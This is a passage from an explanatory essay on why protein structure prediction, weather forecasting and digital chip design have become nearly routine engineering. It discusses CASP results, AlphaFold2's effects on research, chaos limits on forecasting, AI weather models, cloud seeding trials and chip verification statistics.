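### Where prediction still fails

CASP has since added harder tasks. In 2024, CASP16 received predictions for 101 targets from 110 research groups. The table summarizes the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026).

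| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Median best score above 90 out of 100 |
| Complexes of several proteins | Contact score of about 0.8 out of 1 |
| Antibodies bound to their targets | Most successful group did poorly on 3 of 8 |
| Position of a drug-like molecule on a protein | Median error just over 1 ångström for AlphaFold3, on fairly easy targets |
| Strength of binding | Rank correlation of 0.42 |
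| Alternative shapes of one molecule | 1 accurate prediction of an unseen shape among 10 targets |
| RNA | Poor unless a similar structure was already known |

Scores for single proteins barely changed between 2022 and 2024, probably because most predictions already matched the experimental structures to within experimental error. For three targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest corrections to the experimental structures. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for every target. Most of the weak results were for proteins of more than 500 amino acids.

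The contact score for complexes combines the share of predicted contacts between proteins that are real with the share of real contacts that the method predicted. Scores rose enormously in 2022, when groups applied AlphaFold's methods to complexes, but only a little in 2024.

Predicting how an antibody binds its target is harder because the two have no long history of changing together, which is the main clue for other proteins. A person's immune system makes a new antibody in response to an infection. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* reports that developers have tried generating a very large number of candidate structures and using a redesigned network, introduced in AlphaFold3, that does not rely on this shared history. The most successful group in CASP16 combined the first approach with an older, physics-based method of fitting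 molecules together.

Tamarind Bio, a company that runs structure prediction models for customers, reported in *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* that three of the models released in 2026, ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE, beat AlphaFold3 in its own tests. The company had been sceptical because many earlier claims of this kind had failed under independent scrutiny. Before the 2026 contest, CASP (2026) still called complexes involving antibodies and other immune molecules a "major failure area" and gave them their own category.

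The first CASP17 results came out at the end of November 2026. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. Mao and Yang give rankings but no accuracy figures, and we can't tell from rankings alone whether the field as a whole has advanced.

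Alternative shapes are difficult to predict because the correct structure depends on the protein's context. Many proteins change shape when they bind to something or when conditions around them change, and the archive often contains only one of the shapes.

The result for binding strength matters most for medicine. A rank correlation of 0.42 means that the method picks the tighter-binding of two molecules about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers then gave participants the experimental structures of the molecules bound to their proteins, but the predictions did not improve, so the missing information was something other than the structure.

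### A matched comparison with RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, and many RNA molecules also fold into particular shapes. Comparing RNA with protein comes close to a controlled experiment, because both are biological chains that obey the same physics. In CASP16, both had blind targets and were scored in similar ways, and AlphaFold3 made predictions for both. Yet *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* (Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 65 groups that attempted the RNA and DNA targets scored above 0.8 out of 1 on a standard measure of overall shape for an unseen natural RNA. The best AI methods did no better than traditional ones. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*, wrote that the field still seemed to be in a "pre-AlphaFold era".

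Predictors usually got the ordinary pairs of RNA building blocks right, along with the double-helix sections those pairs form. They did badly on the unusual pairs that help hold these sections together. For one typical target, the closest prediction contained none of the six unusual pairs that experimenters had observed.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason RNA structure prediction lags behind protein structure prediction is that few RNA structures are known. About 95% of the Protein Data Bank's entries are proteins, and the archive released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024. At that rate, matching the 130,000 unique protein structures would take more than a thousand years.

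A lack of tests can't explain much of the gap between protein and RNA structure prediction. RNA researchers had their own series of blind challenges, RNA-Puzzles, before RNA joined CASP in 2022. Differences in institutions don't obviously explain the gap either, since RNA researchers use the same archive and contest as protein researchers.

RNA is an imperfect comparison with proteins, though. Kryshtafovych and colleagues accept that RNA may be inherently harder to predict, because its parts interact differently, and that most RNA molecules probably have no single preferred shape. Kretsch and colleagues found that accuracy depended on whether a similar structure was already known, but this does not settle whether the obstacle is scarce data or RNA itself, since a similar structure makes any prediction easier. The best test would be to collect far more data and see whether accuracy rises.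 A similar test may soon be possible for drug-like molecules, because a British project called OpenBind aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures of them bound to proteins within five years.

Better methods might also make up for scarce data. RNAbpFlow, an AI model from Virginia Tech, predicts an RNA's structure using only its sequence and a list of which building blocks pair up. In a blind benchmark, it predicted 12 of 14 structures correctly, while AlphaFold3 predicted 8, according to Zhang (2026), in *AI模型以更少数据精准预测RNA三维结构*. Methods that use related sequences still did somewhat better on larger RNAs. If results like this hold for a wider range of molecules, the number of known structures will limit prediction less than Kryshtafovych and colleagues thought.

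### What changed in biology after AlphaFold2

DeepMind released AlphaFold2 and its first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021. A year later, it expanded the free database to more than 200 million structures. Hill and Stein used the sudden release to study how research changes when AI makes one step much easier.

Hill and Stein first looked at whether researchers had stopped doing the experiments that AlphaFold2 might replace, and found that they had not. Laboratories submitted new structures to the Protein Data Bank at almost the same rate until early 2024, when the study's data end. Over 60% of the structures submitted near the end of that period came from data collected after AlphaFold2's release, so the laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

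One reason structural biologists still run experiments is that predictions help with them. To turn an X-ray pattern into a shape, crystallographers usually start from a similar known structure. Before AlphaFold2, they did this about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no known relative than for other proteins. By the end of the period, the gap was below ten points because they could start from a predicted structure. Another reason is that researchers also want to know what shape a protein takes when it is bound to a particular drug or partner, and AlphaFold2 usually predicts only its default shape. Hill and Stein suggest that structural biologists may also continue with experiments because they are trained to do them. They warn that AI could still replace this work as the models improve and researchers trust them more.

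Next, they compared two groups among 546,646 proteins from SwissProt, a database whose curators select proteins for their biological relevance. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. The rest had none, so the release suddenly gave researchers new information about them. Hill and Stein counted the papers on each protein from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures, and compared the growth rates of the two groups. For example, if papers on the solved group rose from 100 to 110 and papers on the unsolved group rose from 10 to 13.2, the relative increase would be

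(13.2 / 10) / (110 / 100) − 1 = 20%

The actual increase was 16–25% over the whole period after the release, and 35–40% by 2024. Attributing it to AlphaFold2 requires assuming that the numbers of papers on solved and unsolved proteins would otherwise have grown at the same rate. They did so before 2021, which supports the assumption, although solved proteins had been attracting 9 to 18 times as many papers. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold. Because the increase is relative, some of it could reflect researchers leaving familiar proteins rather than doing more work in total.

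Two other studies suggest the same. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that the share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year until the release, then stopped falling. The change was concentrated among proteins with confident AlphaFold2 predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold2 submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate. This is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total if the most active researchers were the most likely to adopt the tool, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they cannot rule out such differences.

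Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research. They counted published experiments that test whether a small molecule binds to a given protein, and saw no significant shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures in three years. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect, and the count misses the many experiments that drug companies never publish. Three years may also be too short for an effect to appear.

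Hill and Stein think a protein's structure is probably not enough to start a drug project. Researchers first need to know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. The increase in basic research suggests that some of this work is under way. Hill and Stein doubt that experimenters had already solved the structures of all the proteins that matter for drugs, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of these.

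### The step that became routine

Predicting the shape of a single protein now nearly passes the four tests of routine engineering. CASP shows that researchers can predict a structure before seeing it. Ordinary practitioners can do it too. Anyone can look up a structure in the free database, and a fully automatic server gave the best results for single proteins in CASP16, although methods with human input had done better for much of the contest's history. The method also works for most new proteins, though less well for those that are very large or have few known relatives.

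Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental results, which found that around 10% of the amino acids with very high confidence scores were meaningfully out of place. That may be good enough for planning an experiment but not for designing a molecule to fit a particular pocket in the protein.

Getting from a protein's shape to a useful drug has not become routine. Chemists still can't reliably calculate how tightly a new molecule will bind, even when they have the correct structure. Many drug candidates that work in the laboratory later fail in people, and the structure doesn't show whether blocking the protein would help a patient. Biologists have no archive of 130,000 correct answers to that question, and each new answer can require years of trials.

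## How can weather be forecast when the atmosphere is chaotic?

Chaos did little harm to protein structure prediction because only the final shape mattered. The atmosphere never settles into a final state, so forecasters have to predict how it changes over time, which makes their field one of the most exposed to chaos. Forecasts a few days ahead are still good enough for airlines, farmers and power companies to plan around, and they have been improving for half a century. This suggests that chaos is not what keeps fields from becoming routine.

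### How fast errors grow

Meteorologists can't measure the atmosphere exactly, so every forecast starts from a state that is slightly wrong. In the simplest kind of chaos, the error grows in proportion to its own size:

E(t) = E₀ × e^(λt)

Here E₀ is the error in the starting state, *t* is the time since the start, and λ (lambda) is the growth rate. The error doubles every 0.69/λ days. Let *M* be the largest error that a user can tolerate. Setting E(t) equal to *M* and solving for time shows how far ahead the forecast is useful:

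T = ln(M / E₀) / λ

If *M* is the error of a forecast that gives the long-run average for the date, *T* is the predictability horizon. Forecasts that must be more accurate than this average have a shorter range.

Suppose errors double every 1.5 days, which makes λ about 0.46 per day. Making the starting state ten times as accurate then extends the forecast by ln(10)/0.46, or about 5 days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 5 days. The accuracy required therefore grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, but the formula sets no upper limit on that length.

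In *Climatic Predictability*, Lorenz (1975) reported that errors doubled in about four days in the earliest simple models of the atmosphere and in two to four days in larger ones. Any single figure is a simplification, because errors in a cloud grow much faster than errors in a storm system 1,000 kilometres wide. Errors in a cloud also stop growing sooner, because there is a limit to how wrong a forecast can be about one cloud. A forecast can therefore be wrong about every cloud by this evening and still be right about tomorrow's storm. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* shows that putting the fastest growth rate into the formula can greatly underestimate how long the large, slow motions stay predictable.

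### Lorenz's argument for a finite limit

Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made chaos famous in 1963 with a system of three equations. Errors in forecasts of this system grow roughly as described above, so a more accurate starting state always allows a longer forecast. In 1969 Lorenz argued that this is not true of the atmosphere. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the argument with an idealized example.

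Imagine perfect observations and a computer model that divides the atmosphere into boxes. The model treats the air inside each box as uniform, and this is its only source of error. It can forecast storm systems seven days ahead. Its owners buy a bigger computer and halve the width of the boxes. The remaining errors now start at a smaller scale, where they grow twice as fast, so the improvement adds only half of the original seven days. The next halving adds a quarter, and so on:

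7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the range of the forecast. Palmer calls this the "real butterfly effect" to distinguish it from the milder sensitivity of the 1963 equations.

Palmer chose the factor of one half for simplicity. Lecture slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), estimate the real factor from the way the wind's energy is spread over motions of different sizes. Let *k* be the number of waves per unit of distance, so that a large *k* means small motions, and let the energy at *k* be proportional to k^(−p). The time that an error needs to spread to motions twice as large is then

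time ∝ k^((p − 3)/2)

In three-dimensional turbulence the spectral exponent *p* is 5/3, and each halving of size multiplies this time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. The times 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … add up to about 2.7 times the first one. If *p* were 3, every halving would add the same amount of time and there would be no limit. According to *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), the atmosphere's exponent is about 3 for large weather systems and changes to about 5/3 at scales below roughly 400 kilometres. The finite limit therefore comes from storms, clouds and smaller eddies.

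*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists early estimates of the forecasting limit: 7 days in 1957, 10 days in 1967 and about 14 days in Lorenz's paper. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* describes a more recent estimate, for which researchers took 12 real weather situations and reduced the error in the starting state in steps to a thousandth of its present size. A simple formula in which errors double every 1.5 days predicts that this would extend forecasts by 15 days. The physics-based model gained only 4 to 5 days, nearly all from the first 90% of the reduction. Forecasters today are still in the range where the simple formula works, and Lorenz's limit would become the main constraint only after about one more tenfold reduction in error.

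Palmer noted in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows rigorously from the equations of fluid motion. According to Physics Today's *Butterfly effects*, a literal butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because friction between air molecules wipes out so small a disturbance. This challenges the butterfly image more than the limit, since disturbances the size of clouds and storms are enough to produce it. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined forecasts of two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were in the large-scale weather pattern, so measuring that pattern better may often help more than measuring small eddies.

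### What made forecasts dependable

Meteorologists know the equations for the motion of air, and a computer can use them to calculate how the air changes over time in boxes about 10 kilometres wide. Meteorologists use simplified formulas for anything smaller than a box, such as the formation of a cloud. A good forecast also requires the present state of the whole atmosphere.

Satellites, weather balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations supply the measurements, but these have gaps and errors. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the new measurements with the previous forecast, giving more weight to whichever is more accurate. Suppose the previous forecast puts a town at 10°C, with a typical error of 1°, and a thermometer there reads 13°C. The thermometer's typical error is 2°, because a reading at one point is a poor guide to the average over a whole grid box. If the two errors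 are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the squares of the errors, so the forecast gets four-fifths of the weight and the thermometer one-fifth. The combined estimate is 10.6°C, with a typical error of about 0.9°, which is smaller than either error alone. Forecast centres do this for millions of values several times a day. Like a thermostat, the process uses feedback, but it corrects the forecaster's estimate of the atmosphere rather than the atmosphere itself.

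Forecasters also need to know how far to trust a particular forecast. Chaos is stronger on some days than on others, so they run an ensemble, typically about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states. The closer together the forecasts stay, the more predictable the weather is. If 15 of the 50 forecasts show rain in a city, the chance of rain is about 30%. Palmer reports that aid agencies now set a threshold probability in advance and send food, water and shelter before a disaster if the forecast probability exceeds it.

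Such a probability is useful only if the event happens about as often as forecast, and forecasters can check this. It should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. ECMWF's member states noted in 2026 that its ensemble forecasts of tropical cyclone positions had gone from too little spread to too much. Forecasters compare their forecasts with what happened every day, which gives them an up-to-date version of the "known failure rate" of routine engineering.

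The standard score for a single forecast is the anomaly correlation. It measures how closely the forecast's departures from the long-run average match the observed ones across a map. A perfect forecast scores 1 and one with no skill scores about 0. Researchers often treat 0.6 as the lowest useful score, and ECMWF uses as a headline measure the number of days until the score falls to 0.8.

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) used ECMWF's scores from 1981 onwards and found that forecasts had improved steadily, by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast was as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Forecasts used to be clearly worse for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean and has few weather stations, than for the Northern Hemisphere. The gap nearly closed around 2000, once better data assimilation let forecasters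 make full use of satellites. Neither the physics nor the chaos had changed, so missing measurements must have been the main reason for the gap.

Forecasts are still improving. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports the largest improvement in over a decade, after an upgrade to the physics-based system in late 2024. The ensemble's errors in temperature and wind near the ground fell by about 10%, but rain forecasts improved by only 0.5–1%.

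### AI forecasting systems

An AI weather model learns from about 40 years of past weather, so its designers don't have to supply the equations of motion. Most of the data comes from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of the global atmosphere since 1940. The model takes the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts its state about 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the starting point for the next one.

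Neural networks can learn a general rule for forecasting from many partly similar past cases, including similar weather in other regions. Experts once thought that forecasting from past weather could not work. Lorenz had considered looking for similar past situations and concluded that close matches were far too rare. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that his method would need about 10^30 years of records, but that estimate assumed a search for matches to the whole atmosphere, which neural networks do not need.

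ECMWF put its AI system, AIFS, into regular operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. For most variables, its errors are 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based system up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts are as good as those the physics-based system makes up to a day closer to the event. It also predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones much better, although it tends to underestimate their strength. Haiden (2026) found that the AI ensemble's five-day winter forecasts outside the tropics usually had 10–20% fewer large temperature errors, though they were not always better over Europe.

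Google DeepMind built two widely used models, GraphCast and an ensemble system called GenCast. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) adapted GraphCast for its own forecasts. Carrier Management (2026) reports that NOAA's AI system produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based version needs. According to NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, its AI ensemble extends forecast skill by about a day. An ensemble that combines 31 AI forecasts with 31 physics-based ones consistently outperforms either set alone, which suggests that the two kinds of model have partly different errors.

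AI has not entirely replaced the older methods. Most AI models depend on physics-based systems for their training data and starting states, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). AIFS works on a grid of 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the physics-based system, so it shows less local detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which AI models failed to forecast events more extreme than any in their training data. ECMWF's own evaluators, Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, consider it an open question whether AIFS's better average skill extends to extreme events.

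Like AI prediction of protein structures, AI weather forecasting built on a large archive of correct answers and a trusted test. Forecasters get new answers even sooner than protein researchers do, because they only have to wait for the forecast date.

### Does AI push back the limit?

AI models forecast well without reproducing the butterfly effect. Selz and Craig tested six of them against ICON, a physics-based model that they ran at several levels of detail. They ran small ensembles of forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of the error in today's starting states. In the most detailed version of ICON, the differences first grew where it was raining, and their energy increased about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. When they varied the size of the starting error in coarser versions of ICON, the results indicated a forecast limit of 12–13 days, although this figure depends on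 how much error a user will accept.

None of the AI models behaved like this. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, tiny errors grew as slowly as large ones, which implies that perfect measurements would allow forecasts any distance ahead. GraphCast showed fast early growth and a limit of about 15 days, but numerical noise from the computer chips caused this, not storms. In two other models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on a different type of processor.

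Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the reason is that the training data leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of the same design, changing only how much detail the data contained. The networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. Those trained on the full data showed rapid error growth much like the real system's, and their forecasts were about seven times worse. A coarse model seems to learn the average effect of clouds on large weather patterns without tracking each cloud and its errors.

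They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead, while the version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, and its errors grew much faster. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the one-hour version must take 24 times as many steps and can add a new error at each. In the simplified atmosphere, however, shortening the steps did not produce the butterfly effect when the fast variables were missing.

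*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) concludes that AI models need better physical constraints to be reliable, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether users would want a more realistic model if it made worse forecasts. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the lack of a butterfly effect in AI models harms ordinary forecasts, because errors in today's starting conditions are large enough to hide it. It could matter in rare situations, such as severe thunderstorms over North America, where errors may spread quickly to larger scales.

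In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) argue from experiments with GraphCast that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 27.5 days, and that errors in clouds may affect it less than Lorenz thought. They ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting state to reduce the error, then repeated this many times over longer and longer periods. For 732 start times in 2020, the adjusted starting states cut the error at ten days by an average of 86%, and the method worked every time. In a smaller set of cases adjusted over 32 days, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

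Because the later weather was used to find the starting state, the adjustments can correct real errors in the measurements, but they can also cancel mistakes that GraphCast is going to make. To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to another model, Pangu-Weather. This reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so some of the improvement was real and much of it was probably specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted information, so the real share may be larger than this comparison suggests.

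In another test, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state using only the first 14 days of weather, and the forecast kept some advantage until nearly day 30. This result is weaker than it looks, because a forecast for day 20 was only six days beyond the last weather they had used. The decisive test would be to find such starting states without knowing the future, which Vonich and Hakim say nobody can yet do. So far, their work shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month if someone chooses the starting state with hindsight, but not that it can forecast a month ahead.

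### Predicting the weather without controlling it

Weather forecasts have improved for decades, but attempts to change the weather have been much less successful. In cloud seeding, the most common method, an aircraft or a generator on the ground releases silver iodide particles into a cloud. Many clouds contain water that stays liquid below 0°C because it has nothing to freeze onto. The particles give this water a surface to freeze onto, and the resulting ice crystals grow and fall as snow or rain.

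This happens in real clouds. In January 2017, researchers seeded clouds from aircraft over the mountains of Idaho when little snow was falling naturally, and radar showed lines of snow that matched the flight paths. *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (Friedrich et al., 2020) measured three such events. Seeding for 20 to 86 minutes produced snow containing roughly 120,000 to 340,000 cubic metres of water.

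It is much harder to establish how much precipitation seeding adds over a whole winter. In Wyoming, researchers seeded one of two mountain ranges at random in 118 cases between 2008 and 2013 and used the other for comparison. *Evaluation of the Wyoming Weather Modification Pilot Program* (Rasmussen et al., 2018) reported no statistically significant effect in the snow gauges, but its computer simulations suggested an increase of about 5% from the seeded clouds. Since only about 30% of the area's yearly precipitation came from suitable clouds, that would add about 1.5% to the annual total. Israel had seeded clouds for decades because early trials were encouraging, but a new randomized trial from 2013 to 2020 found an increase of 1.8%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office found estimates of added precipitation ranging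 from 0 to 20%.

The main problem is that nobody can see how much snow a seeded cloud would have produced without seeding. Researchers have to compare many storms, and storms vary enormously. A common rule says that the number of cases needed in each group is about

n = 16 × (s / d)²

where *s* is the natural variation between cases and *d* is the effect to be detected. If snowfall varies by 50% from storm to storm and seeding adds 5%, a trial needs about 1,600 seeded storms and as many unseeded ones. Comparing each storm with a nearby unseeded area might reduce the unexplained variation to 20%, but the trial would still need about 256 of each. That could take decades in one mountain range.

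Forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, while cloud seeders may wait years for an ambiguous answer about whether seeding worked. Chaos is part of the reason, because no model can predict a particular cloud's snowfall precisely enough to show how much would have fallen without seeding. But seeding takes effect within an hour or two, and larger weather systems can be predicted much further ahead than that. Better simulations of individual clouds would help, provided researchers could check them against enough measured storms.

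Steering whole storms would be harder still. Vonich and Hakim's calculations show that small changes to a starting state can redirect a model's weather for weeks. But those changes covered the whole globe and were about as small as the errors in measuring the atmosphere, so someone trying to make them in the real world could not tell whether they had succeeded.

### What chaos rules out

Nobody can say today which days next March will be rainy, because the atmosphere is chaotic, but we can forecast that March will be warmer than January in London because the seasons follow a regular cycle. Parts of the climate that change slowly can also make averages predictable further ahead than daily weather can be forecast. Lorenz's example was sea surface temperature, which changes much more slowly than the air above it. ECMWF predicted well how the tropical Pacific would cool in 2024 after the warm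 phase called El Niño. Its seasonal forecasts showed only modest skill in 2025, partly because the Pacific had no strong warm or cold phase.

Lorenz also distinguished predicting the order of events from predicting the effect of a change in conditions. Scientists can ask how doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would change the average climate without predicting the weather on a particular day. One difficulty with this kind of prediction is that nobody can check it the next day.

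Weather forecasting up to about a week ahead is close to routine engineering. Forecasters commit to predictions in advance, use the same methods around the world and know how often they are wrong. Chaos limits how far ahead they can do this, but it didn't prevent forecasting from becoming nearly routine, so it can't be the general reason other fields fail to. It is a serious obstacle only when people need details from beyond that limit, which may also be the case for some chaotic animal and plant populations.

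## Why can chips be designed on a computer before they are made?

Designers can work out on a computer most of what a chip will do before a factory makes it. A modern chip is a piece of silicon with up to billions of transistors, which act as electrically controlled switches. Chip designers were able to choose a kind of circuit in which small errors shrink, whereas weather forecasters have to work within the limit set by small errors growing in the atmosphere.

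### Restoring the signal

Suppose that a signal passes through 100 circuits in a row and each one loses 1% of it. The fraction left at the end is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The last circuit receives only 37% of the original signal, and its designer has to know about the 99 circuits before it to interpret that signal. Adding an amplifier to each stage only partly helps, because the amplifiers' errors multiply. If every amplifier is set 0.1% too high, the final signal is about 10% too strong (1.001^100 ≈ 1.1). Amplifiers also strengthen any noise the signal has picked up.

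Digital circuits avoid this by restoring the signal at every stage. In a chip where 0 volts stands for 0 and 1 volt stands for 1, each gate (a small circuit that performs a logical operation such as AND) might treat any input above 0.6 volts as a 1 and any input below 0.4 volts as a 0. It then uses the power supply to produce a new output of at least 0.95 volts for a 1 or at most 0.05 volts for a 0. If a signal drops from 0.95 to 0.94 volts on its way to the next gate, that gate restores it, so the losses never add up.

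The 0.35 volts between the weakest valid output and the weakest acceptable input is called the noise margin. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05 volts, it exceeds the margin in the harmful direction about once in 800 billion trials. When that happens, the next gate outputs a clean signal for the wrong value, so designers keep the margin wide.

Designers treat time similarly. Signals take slightly different times to cross a chip, but its storage elements accept new values only when a shared clock ticks. At a billion ticks a second, a signal has 1 nanosecond to arrive before the next tick. A path through 20 gates that take 0.04 nanoseconds each finishes in 0.8 nanoseconds, with 0.2 to spare. If every path has some time to spare at the worst expected temperature, voltage and quality of manufacture, small differences in speed do not change the result.

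Engineers can therefore test a gate once and reuse it millions of times, anywhere in a chain. Nelson thought that off-line tests usually work only if a design can tolerate the conditions that vary in practice. Restoration provides that tolerance. The drawbacks are that each wire carries only one 0 or 1 at a time and that restoring it uses power.

### Separating design from manufacture

A designer still has to know what the factory can make. Wires may merge if they are too close together or break if they are too thin. In the 1970s most chip designers worked for companies with their own factories and learned these limits from the factory engineers. Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox reduced the limits to a short list of design rules in their textbook *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980). They wrote each rule as a multiple of one length, called λ,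 which depended on the factory's precision. Metal wires, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart, or 6 micrometres if λ was 2 micrometres. A factory that later reduced λ to 1 micrometre could use the same drawing to make the chip at half the size.

In late 1979 Conway's group collected designs from about a dozen universities and arranged for a factory to make them all together, which took about a month. Students could now design working chips without knowing how the factory made them. The design rules wasted some space because they had to be safe in many factories, but this meant the same method could be used from one factory to another.

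Today's rules are much longer, and each factory has its own. Designers of digital chips rarely deal with them directly, because they build with standard cells. These are small ready-made circuits, such as gates and one-bit storage elements, whose speed and power use the supplier has measured. An engineer describes in code how data should move between storage elements at each clock tick. Programs translate this into standard cells, place the cells on the chip and connect them. Each layer lets people ignore most of the layer below, so a programmer needn't think about gates, or a logic designer about the factory's chemistry.

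### Checking a design before manufacture

These layers also let engineers test a design easily before making the chip. Engineers can simulate the written description and run software on the simulated chip. They can also load the design into an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable connections, which runs it much faster than a simulator does.

Simulation covers only the cases that somebody tries. An adder for two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take about 10^22 years. Formal checking uses mathematical proof to cover all the cases. An equivalence check, for example, can prove that the standard cells do the same thing as the description they came from. Other checks prove that a design never breaks a stated rule, though sometimes only for a fixed number of clock ticks.

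A proof can show that a chip design follows a rule, but not that the rule describes what the chip should do. The independent researcher Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, gives the example of an instruction to "preserve throughput". It could mean one transfer on every tick, an average rate when traffic comes in bursts, or a limit on delay. If an engineer picks the wrong meaning, the proof can succeed even though the chip does the wrong thing.

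### How often the first chip works

Off-line tests miss enough problems that most chips need a respin, meaning a corrected design and another round of manufacture. Siemens, which sells chip-design software, and the Wilson Research Group have surveyed engineers about their projects since 2007. Historically, around 30% of chips succeeded without a respin, Harry Foster of Siemens said in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that the share is now 5%.

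| Survey | Chips that worked first time | Implied serious errors per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | About 30% | 1.2 |
| 2022 | 24% | 1.4 |
| 2024 | 14% | 1.9 |
| 2026 | 5% | 3.0 |

The last column is a rough calculation. If serious errors occur independently and average *m* per chip, the chance that a chip has none is e^(−m). That chance falls from 30% to 5% when the average rises from about 1.2 errors to 3, or about two and a half times as many. Three errors among millions of gates is still a very low error rate, but one is enough to force a respin. A field's finished products can therefore have a poor success rate even when their parts are extremely reliable.

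The long-term trend is less certain than the table suggests. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that in 2024 the survey switched from recruiting through industry lists to using a sample provider, so exact figures from before and after the change are not comparable. The organization's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* contradicts this, saying that the 2024 sample came from industry lists.

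The comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable. Only 5% of the 320 chip engineers surveyed in 2026, or about 16 people, reported success, but the fall of more than nine percentage points is well above the sampling error of two or three points for a group that size. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that participation was particularly strong among people working on processors and AI accelerators. These are among the hardest chips to check, so the success rate for simpler chips may be higher.

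Some respins also have little to do with poor prediction. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins involved design errors caused by changes to the specification. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. The decline in first-silicon success is especially pronounced among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. This suggests that newcomers also need experience that published rules and software don't provide.

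Digital design is routine for standard cells and familiar blocks. For a complex new chip, engineers can predict nearly everything about the first version, but they can't predict whether it will be good enough to sell.

### Why checking takes half the time

Checking a chip design, called verification, takes about half of project time, and most projects still run late. One reason is that a chip can be in so many different states. Ariane, a modest open-source processor used as a test case in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), has about 20,000 one-bit storage elements. It therefore has 2^20,000 conceivable states, a number with about 6,000 digits. Most of these states may never occur, but engineers also have to establish that they don't.

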